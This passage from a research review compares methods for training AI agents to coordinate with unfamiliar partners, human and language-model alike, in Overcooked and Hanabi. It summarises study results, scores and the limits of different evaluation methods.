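Varying the kitchen is another way to prepare an agent for unfamiliar states. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) introduce a method called *CECP* in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They train a library of self-play partners on many randomly generated kitchens, then train an agent with these partners, again in varied kitchens. The agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate what its partner will do.

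On average across the five standard kitchens, CECP agents from separate runs earned more together than agents from rival methods did, even though the rivals, including Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi, had trained in those kitchens and CECP had not. CECP also did better with human models. In 100 new kitchens, the methods that had trained in only one kitchen failed.

Varied partners were still needed even with varied kitchens. In a simpler game, two players must reach the same one of two goals and stay there. Players trained by self-play with many different goal positions could handle new positions, but they earned about half as much as CECP when both the positions and the partner were new. Self-play players can evidently form incompatible conventions even when their surroundings keep changing.

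### Language-model partners

Library-trained agents have played Overcooked with language-model partners, but in tests designed to evaluate the language model. *ProAgent* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) paired a language-model agent with five trained agents, including ones trained by self-play, Fictitious Co-Play, Maximum Entropy and COLE. The language model chose tasks such as fetching an onion, and an ordinary path-finding program moved the cook.

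Both players share the score, so ProAgent's average with the five trained agents is also their average with ProAgent. In Counter Circuit, that average was 126 or 129 points, depending on which cook ProAgent controlled, while the trained agents averaged 54 to 101 points over all their partners. In Forced Coordination, the average with ProAgent was 50 or 31, within the trained agents' overall range of 7 to 62. ProAgent may have been an easy partner partly because its cook moved at random when it had no clear goal, which helped break deadlocks.

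*CausalPlan* (2025) and *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) report similar tests. All three studies average their results over several partners, so they don't show which kind of library best prepares an agent for a language model.

Games between language models suggest that arbitrary conventions would be a problem here too. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in a game where Alice sees a cat or a dog and can signal it to Bob with a light. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can also give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, which leaves the pair with 5 points if he then guesses correctly. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" to mean a cat, while GPT-5.2 interpreted it as a dog in one of their games.

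Pairs of different models averaged well below the guaranteed 5 points. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.6 Sol gave up points to show the animal much less often than GPT-5.2 did, although Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 did so more often when they reasoned for longer.

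## Results with human partners

People are the clearest case of a partner from outside a synthetic library, because no training procedure produced them and they change how they play as they get used to an agent. Most studies with live participants use Overcooked. The early ones mainly tested whether training an agent requires records of human play or whether simulated partners are enough.

### The early Overcooked studies

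In 2019, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people online and gave each one agent to play with in all five standard kitchens. Some got a self-play agent, and others got an agent from a small population whose members had trained together. The rest got an agent trained as a best response to a model of human play fitted to recorded games between people. This last agent scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the remaining two. In some kitchens, it and its human partner outscored pairs of people.

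The self-play agents' mistakes were easy to see. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only the top pot and waited there for a soup while their human partner filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they would move in only one direction and kept bumping into their partner until the partner gave way.

Training with the human model helped less with real people than with a second human model held out for testing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learn to work around an agent's habits. In Cramped Room, for example, self-play agents always delivered soup by the same path, and people learned to stay out of the way. A fitted model can't adapt in this way, so tests with such models probably underestimate how well self-play agents perform with people.

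The human model also acted more randomly than a self-play partner, so training with it may simply have prepared the agent for more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely to explain their results, but proposed checking by training one agent in many different kitchens. Other researchers later did this, as described below.

In 2021, Strouse and colleagues tested Fictitious Co-Play with 114 people. Each participant played 20 one-minute games, four in each of five kitchens, and earned ten cents for every soup served. The comparison agents came from self-play, from a population of 32 agents that trained together, and from best-response training against a human model. The Fictitious Co-Play agents served the most soups on average and did at least as well as the others in every kitchen.

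After every two games, participants said which of their last two partners they preferred. They favoured Fictitious Co-Play over every other agent, but their preference for it over the agent trained with a human model was only just significant (p = 0.047), even though it delivered far more soups. They also preferred the agent trained with a human model to the agent from the jointly trained population, although both delivered about the same number of soups.

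With people too, the agent delivered significantly fewer soups when it had trained without the early copies in the library, and participants liked it less. Removing those copies also made the library smaller, but that can't explain much of the difference. In tests with a human model, training with 24 partners (three copies from each of 8 training runs) led to 9.1 deliveries, almost twice as many as training with 32 finished partners.

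The participants' behaviour suggests why training with early copies of partners helps. People stood still for much of the game, as unskilled partners often do but fully trained ones rarely do. An agent trained only with fast, expert partners therefore gets little practice at moving around someone who is standing still.

Strouse and colleagues concluded that an agent could do better without human data than with it. But they had recorded only five games per kitchen, about a third as much data as Carroll and colleagues had, and they kept half of it for testing. A best response to a more accurate human model might have performed better.

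### CoMeDi and generated partners

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* tested CoMeDi with 25 people in 2023. The table gives average scores in Coordination Ring.

| Partner | Average score with people |
|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 3.68 |
| Expert human | 3.25 |
| CoMeDi without mixed play | 2.48 |
| Library rewarded for different actions | 2.24 |
| Self-play | 2.08 |

Participants also rated CoMeDi best on every survey question. However, the agent learned partly by imitating the eight conventions in its library, so the study doesn't directly test best-response training.

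A classifier estimated which of the eight conventions each participant was closest to. For 20 of the 25 people, this was the convention that ordinary self-play had found, yet the self-play agent had the lowest score. Mismatched conventions therefore can't fully explain its poor result. No participant kept to one convention throughout, and a self-play agent has had little practice with partners who depart from the usual pattern. However, the classifier was applied only to games with the CoMeDi agent, so some people may have been adapting to that agent's play.

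In 2024, Liang and colleagues tested agents with 80 people in Counter Circuit and in a harder version, Multi-strategy Counter, where cooks can use onions or tomatoes and a wrong mixture spoils the soup. In the harder kitchen, Maximum Entropy training scored 64 points, the best of the three existing library methods. Training with partners from a generative model of the same library raised the score to 88.

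CoMeDi did badly in the harder kitchen because its library contained no partners that cooked with tomatoes. If one cook adds onions and another adds tomatoes, the pot can end up in a state that neither can fix. Mixed play, the method's protection against sabotage, penalises such states, so it also kept a legitimate way of cooking out of the library. The generative model trained on this library didn't learn to use tomatoes either.

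Human data looked more useful here than in the 2021 study. In the harder kitchen, an ordinary best response to a human model beat all three library methods. Liang and colleagues got their best results by training the generative model on simulated partners, adjusting it with a few dozen human recordings, and drawing partners from it that resembled the people recorded. The resulting agent scored 60% more than the best existing method in Counter Circuit and 43% more in the harder kitchen.

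### Participant studies from 2025 and 2026

Chaudhary and colleagues tested GOAT, which searches a generative model for difficult partners, with 40 people in the same two kitchens. In Counter Circuit, GOAT did no better than Maximum Entropy training or the generative model without the search, perhaps because all three were close to the highest possible score. In Multi-strategy Counter, GOAT scored 38% higher than the best earlier method tested.

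The size of that gain is more informative than the significance tests. One p-value in the harder kitchen is about $10^{-180}$, which is hard to reconcile with 40 people playing one round with each agent. The calculation may have treated many measurements from the same game as independent.

*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) introduces TALENTS, an agent that estimates its partner's strategy during play and adapts to it. The study is especially relevant because it also tested a plain best response to a population. In the experiment, 119 people each played a four-minute game with TALENTS, another with an agent trained on generated partners, and a third with the plain best response. The researchers slowed the agents to the speed of an average human player so that fast key presses couldn't make up for poor coordination. TALENTS scored significantly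 higher than both other agents, and participants rated it above the plain best response for fluency and trust.

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) carried out the check that Carroll and colleagues had proposed. It trained one agent by self-play across a huge range of generated kitchens, with no library and no human data. This agent scored higher with human partners than agents trained with a population did. Practice in many situations can therefore provide much of the benefit that researchers had credited to varied partners or human data.

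In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested CECP, which combines training in varied kitchens with a library of partners. They recruited 73 people and assigned each to one kitchen, either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Each person played one short game with CECP and one with each of five other agents: the self-play agent trained in many kitchens, and agents from Fictitious Co-Play, Maximum Entropy training, CoMeDi and PACE, a method that rewards an agent for identifying its partner. CECP scored significantly higher than all the others, although it had never trained in either kitchen. Participants also found it more adaptable and less frustrating.

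Yet its partners were the least varied of the four libraries Zhang and colleagues measured in these kitchens. The table shows how much partners' action probabilities differed in the same state; higher numbers mean more variety.

| Kitchen | CECP | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum Entropy | CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 0.245 | 0.384 | 0.409 | 0.456 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.334 | 0.377 | 0.366 | 0.493 |

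Variety of action within one kitchen is evidently a poor predictor of how well an agent will work with people. But the study doesn't show how much CECP's own library contributed, because CECP's lead over the self-play agent trained in many kitchens could also come from its practice at predicting the next state of the game.

The studies of generated partners, GOAT, cross-environment training and CECP come from overlapping teams, and in each one the team's new method did best. No independent group has yet repeated these comparisons with human partners.

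### Hanabi with partners derived from human play

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, offer a cheaper and more repeatable test. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games of Hanabi from an online community. They used these games to train test partners to imitate the players, then improved the partners with reinforcement learning that penalised straying from human play.

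The improvement was necessary because pure imitation fails in unfamiliar positions. In three-player games, teams of imitators scored zero about 71% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the improved versions. The improved partners still resembled people in several ways. They gave hints about as often as people did, and in two-player games their most likely action matched the human player's 63% of the time.

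Outside researchers can test agents with these partners only through an online service, which gives them 1,000 games after they register an experiment. These restrictions make it hard to tune an agent to the test. Researchers may train on 3,079 of the human games. The table shows average scores out of 25.

| Method | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.0 | Not tested |
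| Best response to a human model | Released games | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| Imitation improved by reinforcement learning | Released games | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Self-play | None | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the players' conventions | None | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| Imitation alone | Released games | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Best response to a human model | Full collection | 22.6 | 18.8 |

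Fictitious Co-Play did much worse than off-belief learning in two-player Hanabi with humans, even though it trained against a library of 144 policies from 36 training runs. The human players all drew on the H-Group conventions, which separate self-play runs are unlikely to discover by chance. Off-belief learning avoids arbitrary signals, so its partners may have less to misunderstand. The result is evidence against this kind of library in Hanabi, but it comes from a single trained agent and doesn't cover libraries built to include incompatible conventions.

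Averages also don't show how the methods fail. Other-Play's median score with two players was 19, well above its average of 13.9, because some of its games ended in complete failure. By median score, it beats Fictitious Co-Play, whose median was 16.

A separate part of the challenge asks agents to predict what people will do, which is a different skill from cooperating with them. Pure imitation made the best predictions but did worst at the game, while the best response to a human model predicted people very badly but cooperated well in two-player games.

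The test partners have not yet played with people, which Dizdarević and colleagues call the ultimate check. Other agents have played live Hanabi games with people. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two agents trained with human data scored higher with strangers than experts did. The researchers hid who was human by using random names and delaying the agents' moves. Experts were still clearly better partners for other experts than the agents were, although there were few games in each group.

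### What each kind of test misses

Live play is the only direct evidence of how an agent performs with people, but Liang and colleagues point out that people can make up for a poor agent by doing the work themselves, which narrows the gap in scores between agents. They therefore also asked people to rate the agents, and the ratings sometimes disagreed with the scores. In the harder kitchen, replacing a single human model with a generative model of human play didn't raise the agent's score, but people rated the agent more highly.

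*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also reports collisions per delivery in a study with 40 people. Collisions can reveal friction between partners even when the final score is good.

Most of these games last about a minute, which leaves little time for either side to adapt. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), a later paper on TALENTS, gives this as one reason for its four-minute games. In *CooT* (2025), each of the 36 participants plays eight episodes in a row with the same agent. Nearly all the studies pair one person with one agent, but *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) includes teams of two people and one agent, in which the people can also adapt to each other.

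Policies that imitate people allow thousands of identical tests, but they may react to an agent without learning from it as a person would. They are also limited by their training data. The Overcooked models learned from games between two people, which may contain few examples of how someone responds to an agent that does not adapt. The models sometimes got stuck, and Carroll and colleagues had to make them move at random after three steps in the same place. In the earlier comparison of five methods, tests with models of this kind gave much the same ranking as tests with people in Coordination Ring, but were less reliable in Counter Circuit.

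Scripted partners said to resemble people give the weakest evidence about people, because they reflect only the designer's idea of human behaviour. In Balance Beam, for example, the designers called their left-favouring and right-favouring players human-like, but they judged that no script could stand in for people in Overcooked, where people adapt unpredictably.

A script can also turn a small misunderstanding into total failure. One of the partners in *PopGen* fills the pot but never starts it. With this partner, the self-play agent picked up a dish about 22 times per episode but never served a soup, because it didn't start the pot either. A person would probably have noticed and started it. The test exposes a gap in the agent's skills, but it gives little evidence of how often that gap would matter with people.

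### Whether human data is worth collecting

Human data can show an agent conventions and mistakes that simulated partners never produce, and the Hanabi results suggest how much this can help. In two-player games, a best response to a human model scored 19.4 when the model was trained on the released games and 22.6 when it was trained on the full collection. With three players, the full collection raised the score from 11.9 to 18.8. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, since the test partners came from the same collection.

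However, few tasks have 100,000 recorded games. Strouse and colleagues point out that collecting human data is expensive and puts privacy at risk. The Overcooked recordings are also specific to each kitchen, so a new kitchen needs new recordings, whereas CECP worked with people in kitchens it had not trained on. A small collection can even be less useful than a good method that needs no human data, as was the case with off-belief learning in two-player Hanabi.

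The strongest case is for adding a little human data to a large synthetic library, as Liang and colleagues did. Collecting a few dozen recordings is feasible for many tasks, and simulated partners can supply the practice that so few recordings can't provide. But neither the GOAT study nor the CECP study included this combined method, so it is unclear whether human recordings would still improve the best recent agents much.
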